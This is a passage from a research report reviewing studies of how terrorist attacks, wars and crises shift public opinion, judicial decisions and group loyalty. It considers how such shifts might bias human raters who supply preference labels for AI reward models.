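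If raters converged in this way, the usual quality checks could easily miss it. Data buyers tend to treat agreement between raters as a sign of good labels, as NVIDIA did when it chose which judgments to keep. If raters on the left moved toward raters on the right, they would agree more often, so the labels would look more reliable even though they had shifted.

### Liberty against security

The best evidence on the trade-off between liberty and security comes from the United States after September 11. Davis and Silver (2004), in *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, used a national telephone survey in which people had to choose between opposing statements. For example, one statement was that the government should be able to detain noncitizens suspected of belonging to a terrorist organization for as long as it takes, and the other was that nobody should be held for long without a formal charge.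 The questions had no middle option, so they are closer to a rater's task than most survey questions are.

People who felt more threatened supported civil liberties less, but how much less depended on their trust in the government. Those who were very concerned about another attack and always trusted the government were predicted to choose in favor of civil liberties about half the time or slightly less, compared with around 70 percent of the time for those who were unconcerned and never trusted it. Among people with little trust, concern about an attack made hardly any difference, perhaps because they saw the government's new powers as dangerous too.

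Unlike in Britain, greater concern went with less support for civil liberties among both liberals and conservatives. Extremely liberal people were predicted to favor civil liberties in 74 percent of their choices if they felt no concern and 64 percent if they were very concerned. For extremely conservative people, the figures were 66 and 50 percent. Very concerned extreme liberals were therefore predicted to be slightly less protective of civil liberties than unconcerned extreme conservatives.

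Even so, most respondents still defended most rights. Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002) reports on interviews with 1,488 people between November 2001 and January 2002, 84 percent of whom were concerned about another attack. Some 92 percent opposed investigating nonviolent protesters and 82 percent opposed racial profiling, but only 53 percent opposed holding terrorism suspects indefinitely. Sixty percent thought schoolteachers should not have the right to criticize antiterrorism policy in class, which comes close to intolerance in the strict sense. After a modest shift in opinion, a large majority would still oppose investigating protesters, but the majority against indefinite detention could be reversed. Likewise, the preference labels most at risk would be those on which raters are already closely divided.

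The interviewers also tested how firmly people held their positions by giving each side a one-sentence counterargument. They asked those who had accepted indefinite detention to suppose that innocent people could be locked up for a very long time without being charged, and 42 percent moved toward protecting civil liberties. They asked those who had opposed it to suppose that detention would prevent other crimes, and 43 percent moved toward accepting it. AI answers to political questions usually contain such arguments, so raters' choices may depend as much on which arguments an answer includes as on how frightened the raters are.

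The survey is seriously limited as evidence of the attacks' effect because it began two months after them. It compares more worried people with less worried people, and the two groups may already have differed before the attacks. Repeated polls help a little. According to Pew Research Center, 55 percent of Americans said right after the attacks that it was necessary to give up civil liberties to fight terrorism, compared with 40 percent ten years later. A 1997 poll with a similar question had found 32 percent. Such comparisons need nearly identical wording, however. In AP-NORC's *Civil liberties and security* (2021), 54 percent said that giving up rights was "sometimes" necessary, which is easier to agree with than the 2001 statement, so the similar figure doesn't show that support had returned to its 2001 level.

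Some of the change in surveys may also be a change in what people were willing to tell an interviewer. Davis points out that few Americans wanted to appear unpatriotic after September 11, and warns against taking their silence for agreement. This is unlikely to explain all of the change, because the London Bridge effects appeared on a website whose users had good reason to answer honestly: they wanted to know which party suited them. It would make no difference to a reward model, which learns from the choices raters record, whether or not they believe in them.

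Another survey from the same months shows why "threat" should be split here too, into concern about future attacks and anxiety. For *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies* (2005), Huddy, Feldman and colleagues interviewed 1,549 Americans between October 2001 and March 2002. They asked how concerned people were about future attacks and, separately, how often the attacks made them feel anxious, scared, worried or frightened. About 86 percent were very or somewhat concerned about another attack on the country, but just under a third felt scared or frightened even sometimes.

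People who saw a high threat but were not very anxious supported the Bush administration's antiterrorism policies at home and abroad. The highly anxious minority were less supportive of aggressive military action, less approving of the president, and more in favor of withdrawing from world affairs. Huddy and colleagues reason that anxious people avoid risk, and that attacking terrorists abroad may provoke another strike. Surveillance at home carries no such risk for most people, so they expected anxiety to reduce support for it less, or even increase it. Experiments show a similar split between fear and anger. Average opinion after an attack therefore depends on how many people are concerned and how many are badly frightened, and that mix could be different among raters who live near the attack.

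### Attacks that do not move people to the right

According to a popular theory, people who feel threatened turn to conservative ideas because those ideas offer a sense of order and certainty. Much of the evidence so far fits this theory, but most of that evidence concerns Islamist attacks. Far-right terrorism is a good test of the theory because the attackers claim to be defending the majority.

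*Terrorism, perpetrators and polarization* (Bove, Di Leo and colleagues, 2025) studied four attacks in Britain that coincided with a large political survey. Islamists carried out two of them, the Manchester Arena bombing and the 2019 London Bridge stabbing. The other two were the far-right murder of the member of parliament Jo Cox in 2016 and the attack on Muslim worshippers in Finsbury Park in 2017. Respondents rated how much they liked the Conservative and Labour parties from 0 to 10, and the study measured polarization as the gap between the two ratings. It compared people interviewed in the week before each attack with people interviewed in the week after.

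Polarization rose by 0.09 points after the Islamist attacks and fell by 0.17 points after the far-right ones. Pooled across all four attacks, the change was practically zero. The two attacks of each type moved polarization in the same direction, and the Finsbury Park and London Bridge attacks had a similar number of victims, so severity is unlikely to explain the difference. We can't tell from a narrower gap between the parties alone whether anyone moved left or right. However, Bove and colleagues found that Conservatives were more likely to move away from right-wing positions after the far-right attacks.

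They suggest three reasons why responses to the Islamist and far-right attacks differed. The Islamist attackers struck members of the public at random, so anyone might feel in danger, whereas the far-right attackers chose particular victims. Islamist attacks also set off arguments about immigration, on which the parties disagree. Finally, people tend to be especially hard on members of their own group who disgrace it, so white Britons may have wanted to distance themselves from the far-right attackers and their ideas.

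Godefroidt also found a higher average correlation with outgroup hostility for Islamist terrorism (0.121) than for other terrorism (0.056), and the true value of the second could easily be zero. The evidence is limited, though, because only 2 percent of all the estimates concern the extreme right. Eadeh and Lambert also contrast Islamist terrorism with environmental disasters and mass shootings, and treat the reaction to Islamist terrorism as a special case rather than a general response to danger.

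Several well-designed studies of Islamist attacks found little or no change in attitudes to outsiders. In *Terrorism and Political Attitudes*, Peri, Rees and Smith (2021) used the European Social Survey, which is conducted in more than 20 countries every two years. They compared answers before and after every fatal attack that had at least two weeks of interviews in the same country on either side, which gave them 16 comparisons in nine countries. On a 0-to-10 scale of whether immigrants make the country a worse or better place to live, answers were 0.16 points more favorable after an attack, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

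Attitudes toward immigrants moved in different directions after different attacks. Dutch respondents became 0.4 points less favorable to immigrants after a jihadist murdered the filmmaker Theo van Gogh in 2004. Swedish respondents became more favorable after a suicide bombing in Stockholm in 2010. In Spain, people wanted fewer immigrants after a bombing at Madrid airport, although the bombers belonged to the Basque separatist group ETA. When researchers run this many comparisons, a few will look striking by chance, so basing a theory on any one of them would be unwise.

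Peri and colleagues found little change in attitudes to immigrants in France after the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in January 2015, despite the enormous public anger it provoked. They cite a 2018 study by Silva that used the same survey to compare the week before the attack with the week after, and also found little change in France or elsewhere in Europe. However, trust in parliament rose by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and satisfaction with the government rose by 0.8.

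These null results conflict with the average of 0.16 less than they seem to. Peri and colleagues included every fatal attack that met their conditions, even killings of a single police officer or civilian, while most researchers choose attacks that made headlines around the world. They also asked about immigrants rather than security policy, and after the London Bridge attacks opinion on immigration moved only about half as much as opinion on security. An effect that small would be hard to detect in 16 scattered comparisons. A developer's situation is closer to that of Peri and colleagues, because data collection will coincide with many minor attacks and very few like September 11. In most months there may be no effect to detect.

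The rise in trust could itself affect labels, because raters who trust their government more may prefer answers that defer to it. Support for civil liberties also fell most with perceived threat among Americans who trusted the government, so an attack that raises both trust and threat could have a larger effect than either would alone. But attacks may not often produce such rallies. In Godefroidt's analysis, the average correlation between terrorism and rallying was 0.155 in the United States, 0.004 in Israel and 0.053 elsewhere, and studies of September 11 account for much of the American figure.

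What "the right" stands for can also change. Peri and colleagues describe research by Gould and Klor (2010), who found that terror attacks made Israelis more likely to support right-wing parties and also more willing to give up territory to the Palestinians in a peace agreement. Gould and Klor attribute this to changes in the parties' platforms, as the right-wing Likud came to accept concessions it had once ruled out. A developer who sorted labels into left and right would have seen the shift toward right-wing parties but missed the greater willingness to give up territory.

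### People and places missing from the research

Of Godefroidt's 326 studies, only seven took place outside Western countries and Israel: two in Nigeria and one each in Colombia, Egypt, Morocco, Pakistan and South Africa. The United States had 122 and Israel 63. This is a serious gap for preference data, because many data workers live in low-wage countries that researchers have barely studied. Results from the United States and Israel may not hold even in the rest of the West. The average correlation between terrorism and outgroup hostility was about 0.16 in each of those two countries and 0.084 everywhere else.

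The finding that people do not get used to attacks may also not apply elsewhere, because Islamist attacks are still rare in any one Western country. Where bombings are frequent, people might become numb to them, or might become a little less tolerant after each one.

The averages are also a poor guide to raters who belong to a minority, because only 15 of the 326 studies focused on minority groups. The few existing results suggest that such people react differently. In the survey after September 11, African Americans were more reluctant than white or Hispanic Americans to trade civil liberties for security. Bove and colleagues found that British followers of minority religions, such as Muslims, Hindus and Sikhs, became more polarized than others after Islamist attacks, and suspect that these people were facing more discrimination. A Muslim rater in Lahore who reads about an attack in Paris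 may worry less about the next bomb than about what people will now think of Muslims. That rater could well become more protective of civil liberties when comparing two answers about profiling airline passengers, while a colleague in Paris becomes less so.

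## Punishment and group bias in courts during periods of violence

Judges, like paid raters, work through case after case under written rules, and someone may review their decisions. Survey respondents usually give an opinion once, and nobody checks it. Courts also keep records, so researchers can compare decisions made before and after an attack. They often find that judges became harsher, mostly toward people from the group that the public blamed for the violence.

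The comparison between judges and raters fails in several places. A judge hears evidence and decides what happens to a real person, but a rater spends a few minutes on two pieces of text. Many judges have lifetime appointments, while a vendor can drop a rater whose labels look odd. Legal training and high stakes may make judges harder to sway than raters, but judges also come face to face with members of the group in the news.

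Judges also decide one case at a time, whereas a label records only which of two answers is better. After an attack, a rater who has grown colder toward foreigners might like both answers about an immigrant less than before and still prefer the same one. The size of an effect in courts is therefore a poor guide to its size in labels. Court studies are more useful for learning which kinds of decisions change and whether professional safeguards prevent those changes.

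### Shared ethnicity in Israeli small claims courts

In *Judicial Ingroup Bias in the Shadow of Terrorism*, Shayo and Zussman (2011) studied Israeli small claims courts between 2000 and 2004, a period that included most of the second Palestinian uprising. Whether an Arab or a Jewish judge heard a claim was effectively random, so both groups of judges received the same mix of claims, even if Arab and Jewish plaintiffs brought claims of different strength. The researchers could therefore check whether plaintiffs did better in front of a judge of their own ethnicity.

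A claim was about 17 to 20 percentage points more likely to succeed if the judge and the plaintiff shared an ethnicity. This bias was larger when there had been more terrorism near the court in the year before the ruling.

Random assignment makes the bias itself hard to dispute, but nobody assigned terrorism at random. Places with many attacks may differ from quieter ones in other ways, such as how well Arabs and Jews got along there beforehand. The comparison also can't show which judges were being unfair, because there was no neutral judge to measure them against. (In a later study, Shayo and Zussman found no general fading of the bias after the violence fell.)

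If raters behaved like these judges, a pool recruited from one side of a conflict would pass its bias on to the reward model. In a pool with equal numbers from both sides, strong biases could roughly cancel out in the average label.

Other research on Israeli courts found no effect of war. Einat and Toys (2023), in *The Effects of Wartime on Discrimination*, examined 20 years of requests to magistrates to revoke convictions for minor offenses. Periods of heightened hostilities did not change how Arab defendants fared compared with Jewish ones, whatever the judge's ethnicity. But according to *Blind Justice or Blind Justices*, Jewish judges refused such requests from Arab defendants more often than from Jewish defendants, while Arab judges treated the two groups alike.

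The results may conflict because Shayo and Zussman measured terrorism near each court, while Einat and Toys compared calmer periods with more violent ones. If judges respond mainly to nearby attacks, comparing periods could hide the effect. The link with terrorism in the small claims courts may instead have reflected other differences between places.

### Federal sentencing after September 11

In *Contagious Animosity in the Field*, McConnell and Rasul (2020) studied 40,228 men whom US federal judges sentenced in the 180 days before or after September 11, 2001. All had committed their offenses before the attacks, so the results can't reflect a change in the crimes themselves. The researchers compared the change in outcomes for Hispanic and Black defendants with the change for white defendants.

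Federal judges at the time had to use a grid of 258 cells, which combined 43 levels of severity with six categories of criminal history. Each cell gave a range of months in prison. A robbery, for example, started at severity level 20, and a gun added 5 levels. Judges who found mitigating circumstances could go below the range if they explained why in writing, and they did so in 17 percent of cases.

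After the attacks, Hispanic defendants became 3.8 percentage points less likely to receive such a reduction, relative to white defendants. Black defendants' chances did not change. The researchers could not detect a change in Hispanic defendants' average sentence, because most had little chance of a reduction to begin with. But among defendants with a fairly good chance of one, sentences for Hispanic men grew by just over two months relative to those for white men. Before the attacks, the sentencing gap between otherwise similar Hispanic and white defendants had been about four months.

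Prosecutors also changed their behavior. In a smaller sample of about 3,600 defendants, Hispanic men charged just after the attacks were about 7 percentage points more likely to face a charge with a mandatory minimum sentence.

None of the hijackers was Hispanic, and the most common federal offenses were drug trafficking, immigration offenses and fraud. If judges had become harsher in general, white and Black defendants should have lost reductions too, and if the judges, who were mostly white, had only become more generous to their own group, white defendants should have gained some. Neither happened, and McConnell and Rasul conclude that hostility toward Muslims spread to Hispanic people, which they call contagious animosity. They suggest this happened because politicians and officials were linking terrorism to immigration and the Mexican border. Their data did not include religion, so they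 could not check whether judges had also become harsher toward Muslims.

The Patriot Act, which became law 45 days after the attacks and dealt largely with immigration, does not seem to explain the drop in reductions. The drop began before the act, and immigration cases did not drive it. Hispanic citizens and noncitizens both lost reductions, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

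Judges may also have come to expect more reoffending from Hispanic defendants, and this explanation is harder to rule out. McConnell and Rasul point out that the change was smaller in districts with more Hispanic judges, whereas a real increase in risk should have influenced every judge. But they knew only the makeup of each district's bench, not who had decided each case, and districts with many Hispanic judges differ from others in many ways. The evidence for a difference between Hispanic and Black defendants, on which the argument about contagion depends, is also only moderately strong. If the attacks had affected both groups equally, a difference at least this large would still appear by chance about 4 times in 100.

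### Asylum decisions after attacks

Asylum cases relate more closely to terrorism because a judge may wonder whether the applicant is dangerous. In *Terrorism, Immigration and Asylum Approval*, Brodeur and Wright (2019) analyzed 48,340 decisions that US immigration judges made within 180 days of September 11. Applicants must show a "well-founded" fear of persecution, and judges interpret this standard very differently. In New York in 2001, judges' approval rates ranged from 6 to 93 percent. Courts assign cases at random, so applicants from Muslim countries were not systematically given stricter judges.

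After the September 11 attacks, applicants from Muslim-majority countries became 3.2 to 3.8 percentage points less likely to win asylum, relative to other applicants. Their approval rate averaged 28 percent between 2000 and 2004, so a drop of that size would mean that about one in eight applicants who would otherwise have won asylum were denied it. The drop was 6 to 10 points for applicants from the hijackers' home countries, though there were few such cases. No such drop appeared around September 11 in 2000, 2002 or 2003. After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, on another continent, the approval rate for applicants from Muslim-majority countries fell by a further 2 to 3 points.

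In the railway station example, support for the answer defending trials would drop from 73 in 100 to about 69 if raters' odds of choosing it fell by the same proportion as the odds of being granted asylum did. The estimate from survey results was about 67.

The pool of applicants probably didn't change much, because the backlog was so long that people with hearings in those months had generally applied before the attacks. Changes in their home countries could still have affected decisions. The Taliban lost power in Afghanistan during the period, which may have weakened some Afghans' claims, but that wouldn't explain the drop after Madrid.

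The main dispute is about why judges changed. Brodeur and Wright interpret their results as evidence that emotions affect judges, but they acknowledge that judges may instead have come to believe that terrorism is more common and that people from Muslim countries are more likely to be terrorists. Mensah and Opoku-Agyemang (2018), in *Innocent until Stereotyped Guilty?*, favor a similar explanation, that judges stereotype asylum seekers as potential terrorists. Like Brodeur and Wright, they found that asylum approvals fall after terrorist attacks, and their method relies on the fact that whether a planned attack succeeds is partly luck. The difference matters to AI developers because a rater's anger may pass in weeks, while a stereotype can feel to the rater like something learned.

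### Whether training, rules and review remove the effect

All these judges had legal training and a duty to treat people equally, so training and written rules don't remove the effect, though they may limit it. In the federal courts, the change came where the grid left judges a choice, mostly in reductions for miscellaneous reasons and for defendants whose criminal record, in the judge's opinion, made them look worse than they were. Guidelines for raters leave similar choices. They can require raters to mark down prejudiced answers, but each rater still has to decide which answers are prejudiced.

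Another weakness of the federal rules was that judges had to explain in writing why they granted a reduction but not why they withheld one, so a judge who became harsher could stop granting reductions without explanation. HelpSteer3-Preference is better in this respect, because raters have to write a short justification whichever answer they prefer.

Parole boards offer a test of rules that decision-makers are free to ignore. *How do Parole Boards Respond to Large, Societal Shocks?* (McConnell, Tan and Zapryanova, 2024) studied 4,832 Black men in prison in Georgia, 222 of them Muslim. A staff member used a scoring grid to recommend how long each man should serve, and the recommendation went into a file that also stated his religion. Five board members then reviewed the file one at a time, in random order, and three matching votes decided the case.

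After September 11, Muslim prisoners' chance of getting parole fell by 12 percentage points relative to that of non-Muslims. They served about 200 days longer, an increase of 23 percent, and the effect persisted for several years. McConnell and colleagues found no change in Muslims' behavior in prison, or in the job market they would return to, that could explain it. The effect was strongest for prisoners who already seemed likely to reoffend. Its size is uncertain because there were only about 110 Muslims on each side of the comparison.

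The requirement of three votes out of five did not protect these prisoners, presumably because several members changed in the same direction. NVIDIA had several raters judge each pair of answers, which helps when one rater is careless or eccentric, but not when the same news has affected all of them.

Experience may offer some protection. In *Minority Salience and Criminal Justice Decisions*, Hanemaaijer, Ketel and Marie (2024) studied Dutch courts after the murder of the lawyer Derk Wiersum in Amsterdam on September 18, 2019. Wiersum represented a key witness against a drug gang that the Dutch press calls the "Mocro Maffia" because some of its leaders are of Moroccan descent. The murder was a gangland killing rather than terrorism, but the justice minister called it an attack on the rule of law, and intense media coverage lasted about four weeks.

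The researchers compared decisions in the four weeks before and after the murder, using the same weeks of the five previous years as a baseline. Among defendants who went to prison, sentences for those of Moroccan descent rose by 79 percent relative to other defendants, or about three months. Because the study covers so few weeks, the direction of this result is more reliable than its exact size. Police and prosecutors did not detectably change their decisions, and neither did judges when deciding whether to send someone to prison. Hanemaaijer and colleagues suspect that sentence length changed because it is the most discretionary of these decisions. *Let My People Go* (2010) reports a pattern in Israeli bail hearings that doesn't fit this explanation neatly, since judges favored their own ethnic group when deciding whether to detain someone, but not when deciding for how long.

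In the Netherlands, the increase was smaller in courts whose judges had more experience with Moroccan defendants. In the American federal courts, McConnell and Rasul found no sign that districts with older or more senior judges changed less. Perhaps familiarity with the group in the news helps more than years on the job, though both comparisons use averages for whole courts and can't show how individual judges behaved. A vendor might therefore get more protection from raters who know the people a prompt is about than from raters with long experience in the job.

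Review by higher courts did little to correct these effects. Hanemaaijer and colleagues' result stayed the same when they accounted for changes on appeal. Most American asylum decisions are never appealed, and Brodeur and Wright note that the appeals board usually upholds those that are. In Israel, *Blind Justice or Blind Justices* found that higher courts rarely changed magistrates' decisions on revoking convictions, and that a 2012 law to structure judges' discretion did not narrow the ethnic gap. A reviewer at a rating vendor would probably check labels within days, while following the same news as the raters.

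### How far the effect reaches beyond the attack

Most of these cases were unrelated to the violence that preceded them. The prisoners in Georgia had committed their crimes before September 11, and Hanemaaijer and colleagues ruled out links between defendants and the drug gang as an explanation for their result. A crisis can therefore affect decisions unrelated to it, just as students' anger at one offender carried over to others in the laboratory experiments.

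In courts, however, the change usually followed group membership. Black defendants in the federal courts saw no overall change, even though Georgia's parole board treated Black Muslims much worse. Both findings can be true because Muslims are a small fraction of Black prisoners. Dutch judges did not give longer sentences to defendants of Turkish descent, who belong to the country's other large, disadvantaged Muslim minority. Hispanic defendants in the United States are the main exception, and even in their case the hostility seems to have followed a connection that politicians were making at the time.

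Sometimes violence does not even change how courts treat the group blamed for it. Hanemaaijer and colleagues cite a study by Bindler and colleagues, which found that defendants with Irish names fared worse in 19th-century London courts but that Irish republican bombing campaigns did not widen the gap. As with the surveys, such null results deserve some weight because researchers tend to study shocking events.

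There is some evidence that courts also become harsher more generally. Brodeur and Wright describe a French study by Philippe and Ouss in which sentences in jury trials were 2.4 percent longer after news about unrelated crimes. Other kinds of bad news had no effect. An increase that small would be hard to find in preference labels.

If raters react as judges do, the labels most at risk include some on prompts that don't mention terrorism. Suppose a landlord asks an AI model whether to give a tenant another month to pay the rent. One answer recommends patience, and the other recommends starting eviction. After an attack by Islamists, raters might favor eviction more than before if the tenant is named Mohammed, but not if he is named Peter. A developer who checked only the prompts that mention terrorism would miss this change.

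## What war does to group loyalty, and how long changed attitudes last

Most terrorist attacks end within hours and most people see them only on a screen, but a war can last for years, and many of the people who live through one lose relatives or their homes. Researchers have mostly found that survivors share more and do more for their communities. They disagree about whether this goodwill extends to people outside the survivors' own group. If it doesn't, a rater who has lived through a war may favor neighbors over outsiders more than before, without feeling any hostility toward the outsiders.

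### Cooperation after war

*Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reanalyzed the original data from 16 studies of people who had lived through wars in countries such as Sierra Leone, Uganda, Nepal and Tajikistan. Nearly all of these studies compared people in the same society who had experienced different amounts of violence. In one, researchers surveyed more than 10,000 households in Sierra Leone three to five years after the civil war of 1991–2002. About 44 percent of respondents reported a killing in their household. People from households that had suffered directly were 6.5 percentage points more likely than others to attend community meetings and 2.6 points more likely to vote.

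Across all the studies, exposure to wartime violence raised a combined index of cooperation by 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations. The effect was larger for community leadership (0.16 to 0.17) and for behavior in experimental games played for money or prizes (0.17 to 0.18), but close to zero for self-reported trust.

Wartime violence is not random, so these differences may have existed before the war. Fighters may target prominent families, for instance, who probably went to more meetings to begin with. To address this, researchers compare neighbors within one village, or look only at people who were too young to be community leaders at the time. The results are similar whichever method they use, which is reassuring, although no method can rule out every hidden difference.

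A bigger problem for preference data is that this research compares people within the same country. If a war changes everyone equally, people with more and less exposure to it will still give the same answers, and the study will find no effect. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't show what war does to a society as a whole. A team of raters in a capital city far from the front could all shift together, and this kind of research would miss it.

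The synthesis also counts some punishment as cooperation. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Rejecting an unfair offer counts as cooperative because the player gives up money to punish unfairness. A rater who became more cooperative in this sense might be more helpful to neighbors and also more punitive toward cheats.

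### Sharing games in Georgia and Sierra Leone

The most detailed evidence on how people treat their own group and outsiders comes from Bauer, Cassar and colleagues (2014), in *War's Enduring Effects on the Development of Egalitarian Motivations and In-Group Biases*. They tested 543 children aged 3 to 12 in the Republic of Georgia, six months after its one-week war with Russia in August 2008, and 586 adults in 21 villages in Sierra Leone, eight years after its civil war. In Georgia, aircraft, artillery and tanks caused most of the damage, and the Russian soldiers didn't know the local families, so they could hardly have singled out children of a particular character.

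Each participant made a few choices about how to divide tokens with an anonymous partner. Some had a partner from their own classroom or village, while others had one from a different Georgian school or a distant village in Sierra Leone.

In the Sharing Game, adults in Sierra Leone chose between 10 tokens each and a split that gave them 15 and their partner 5. Choosing equality meant giving up 5 tokens. In the Envy Game, they chose between 10 tokens each and a split that gave them 13 and their partner 16. Choosing equality left both players with fewer tokens, and its only benefit to the chooser was not ending up with less than their partner. The children in Georgia chose between similar splits with fewer tokens, which they exchanged for sweets, pencils and toys.

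The table gives the percentage of people who chose the equal split, first among those the war affected least and then among those it affected most. The figures for Georgia are for children aged 7 to 12, and those for Sierra Leone are for adults who were about 7 to 20 during the war.

| Game and partner | Republic of Georgia | Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing Game, own group | 49 → 68 | 32 → 57 |
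| Sharing Game, outsider | 51 → 32 | no clear change |
| Envy Game, own group | 25 → 58 | 16 → 43 |
| Envy Game, outsider | 43 → 32 | 36 → 18 |

In the Sharing Game, the least affected people treated outsiders much like their own group, but among Georgian children displaced by the war, the gap between the two was 36 points. Only 75 displaced children aged 7 to 12 and 38 of the most affected people in Sierra Leone took part, and the researchers divided each of these groups between partners from their own group and outsiders. Taken alone, the increases in sharing within the group could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for the wider gap between own group and outsiders in Georgia, and for the increase in equal choices in the Envy Game.

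The increase was in players who chose equal shares every time, even when that left both players with less. In the Envy Game, a Georgian child who insisted on equality gave up one prize and left a classmate with two fewer. The number of purely generous players, who chose whatever was best for their partner in both games, did not clearly change, so the results should not be read as simple kindness. Asked why she had chosen equality, one girl said that people sometimes fight when one has more than another.

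The effect of war depended heavily on age. In Georgia, children who were 3 to 6 years old when tested showed no effect. In Sierra Leone, among people who had been 7 to 20 during the war, those most affected chose equality with a fellow villager more often than those least affected, by 26 points in the Sharing Game and 31 in the Envy Game. Among people who had been older than 20, the differences were 17 and 4 points. The researchers suggest that war has lasting effects on people who experience it between about age 7 and about age 20. The existence of such a sensitive period is more believable than its exact limits, because the lower limit comes only from Georgia, the upper limit comes only from Sierra Leone, and an upper limit of 21 fits almost as well.

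### Does the goodwill reach outsiders?

When Bauer and colleagues pooled all the games that identified the partner, exposure to war raised cooperation with people's own group by 0.24 to 0.25 standard deviations. The effect for outsiders was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. The difference is statistically reliable, but only four estimates involved outsiders, compared with 12 for people's own group.

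Other studies support the narrow reading that war increases cooperation mainly within a person's own group. Young street soccer players in Sierra Leone who had seen more of the war gave more to teammates in a sharing game, but not to opponents. They also got more yellow and red cards in matches. In Tajikistan, where neighbors had fought each other in the civil war of the 1990s, researchers paired people with an unnamed person from their own village, who might have been on the other side. People with more experience of the violence trusted that partner less, particularly where the opposing groups lived side by side. These people also joined more local groups, perhaps because they could choose their company there.

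There are also reasons to doubt that war makes people parochial. On average, people exposed to war treated outsiders no worse than other people did. In surveys that asked directly about trust, exposure to war had almost no effect on trust in either people's own group or outsiders. A study of 70 countries found that victims of ordinary crime became more active in their communities by about as much as victims of war. The usual evolutionary explanation is that people unite when a rival group threatens them. Ordinary crime usually doesn't involve a rival group, so either the explanation is incomplete or some other process has the same result. Bauer and colleagues themselves describe the bias toward people's own group as somewhat speculative.

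On this evidence, war probably improves relations within a group more than relations with outsiders. Whether it also damages relations with outsiders depends on who they are. The outsiders in Georgia and Sierra Leone were strangers rather than enemies, and displaced Georgian children, for example, were not asked to share with Russians.

Stronger loyalty to one's own group could affect labels even without hostility to outsiders. Suppose a town official asks an AI model how to divide 50 places in a shelter between local families and people who have fled from another region. One answer recommends going by need, and the other housing local families first. A rater who has become more devoted to the town might switch to the second answer and still wish the newcomers well. A developer who searched the labels for signs of hostility would find none, because neither answer contains any.

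Some evolutionary researchers suspect that war makes people follow their group's norms more closely, whatever those norms are. If so, people from a religious community might attend more services after a war and become more disapproving of homosexuality. The synthesis presents this as a prediction of the theory, without data to test it. The prediction is worth testing because it implies that a war could shift labels on subjects unrelated to war, and in different directions in different places.

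### Israeli opinion before and after October 7

Surveys from Israel cover people during a war rather than years later. In 2023 the country went through two very different crises. The government's plan to overhaul the judiciary brought months of mass protest from January. On October 7, Hamas attacked from Gaza, and a long war followed.

In *Crisis Democracy and Public Opinion*, Hirschberger used repeated surveys to compare support for liberal democratic values before and after each crisis, on eight measures of liberty and equality. After the judicial overhaul, support rose among right-wing voters as well as those of the center and left. After the war began, it fell in both camps, but only on subjects closely related to the war, such as free speech and equality for Arab citizens. A threat to institutions and a threat to people's lives therefore moved opinion in opposite directions. Knowing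 that there is a crisis is not enough to predict which way opinion will move, just as knowing that there was a threat was not enough in the laboratory experiments.

The order of events also makes the second change harder to interpret. If the protests had pushed support for liberal values unusually high, some of the later fall may have been a return to normal. A developer who compared wartime labels with labels from the month before could likewise mistake a return to normal for an effect of the war, because the month before a crisis isn't always calm.

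Reichman University's *How the October 7th War Shapes Jewish Attitudes* reports that average support for equality for Arab citizens fell from 0.49 to 0.43 among Jewish supporters of the governing coalition, and from 0.73 to 0.69 among those of the opposition. The gap between the camps grew slightly, whereas left and right moved closer together after the 2005 London bombings. A crisis could therefore raise or lower agreement between raters.

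Before the war the two camps were 0.24 apart, four to six times as far as the war moved either camp. If a vendor replaced a rater who supports the opposition with one who supports the coalition, the labels on such a subject might therefore change more than they would if a war began and the original rater stayed.

Some findings point toward a wider sense of community. After October 7, Arab citizens of Israel, roughly a fifth of the population, had family or national ties to Palestinians and lived alongside Jewish neighbors who might suspect them. In November 2023, 69.8 percent of them said that the war had harmed solidarity between Arabs and Jews, according to Tel Aviv University's *The War's Unexpected Impact on Coexistence in Israel* (2024). But by June 2024, 51.6 percent said that the war had created a sense of shared destiny between Arabs and Jews, and 57.8 percent said so late that year.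 The Israel Democracy Institute's *Special Survey*, from the first months of the war, found that about two-thirds of Arab citizens felt part of the state and that 86.5 percent supported helping with civilian volunteering.

These numbers don't support a strong conclusion, because the surveys asked different questions. One asked about harm to solidarity and the next about shared destiny, and people can feel that they share a destiny without caring more about each other. In the Israel Democracy Institute's survey, 71 percent of Arab citizens said that they did not feel comfortable expressing themselves freely on social media, and some of them were probably careful with the interviewer too. The Moshe Dayan Center's *Arab Society in Israel following October 7* questions the more optimistic polls, pointing to a survey in which Arab citizens split almost evenly, 47 to 44 percent, on whether Israel's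 military response was justified.

These surveys all took place during the war, so they cannot show whether the changes are temporary. Finding out would require surveying people after the danger has passed.

### How quickly reactions to an attack fade

Terrorist attacks offer a better test of how long changed attitudes last, because the immediate danger usually passes quickly. One comparison in Godefroidt's meta-analysis appears to address this directly. In studies that measured exposure to terrorism, or worry about it, at the same time as hostility to outgroups, the average correlation between the two was 0.143. In studies that measured them at least a day apart, it was 0.062. On the 100-point scale of warm and cold feelings, these correlations correspond to shifts of about 8 and 3 points.

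British attitudes to Muslims and immigrants were still more negative a month after the London bombings, which suggests that hostility does not shrink by more than half every day. At that rate, practically none would remain after a week.

The two averages come from different studies, which differ in more than timing. Surveys that measure fear of terrorism and dislike of immigrants in a single questionnaire fall into the "same time" group. Some of the correlation in these surveys predates any attack, so a delay would not have removed it. The "at least a day" group is also very broad, since it can include delays of one night and of many months. For conservative attitudes, the contrast was weaker (0.137 against 0.084), and a difference that large would arise by chance about 6 times in 100.

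Measuring how quickly changed attitudes fade requires asking the same people, or comparable samples, the same questions at several dates after an event. Such evidence is scarce, and only 22 of the 326 studies in the meta-analysis followed opinion over time.

Studies that track attitudes after a single attack mostly find short-lived effects. Epifanio, Giani and Ivandic found that the 2005 London bombings changed attitudes to counterterrorism policies only in the weeks that followed. Mancosu and Ferrín Pereira found that the rise in negative attitudes to immigrants after the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing was very brief.

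Other researchers studied eight deadly jihadist attacks that happened while interviews for the European Social Survey were under way. They compared people interviewed before each attack with those interviewed in the 14, 21, 28 or 35 days after it. The length of the period made no difference, although longer periods should have shown smaller effects if reactions faded within weeks. This is weak evidence against fading, because the study measured trust in institutions, which on average had barely changed in the first place. The 35-day period also includes the first 14 days, so a brief reaction would still count toward the result.

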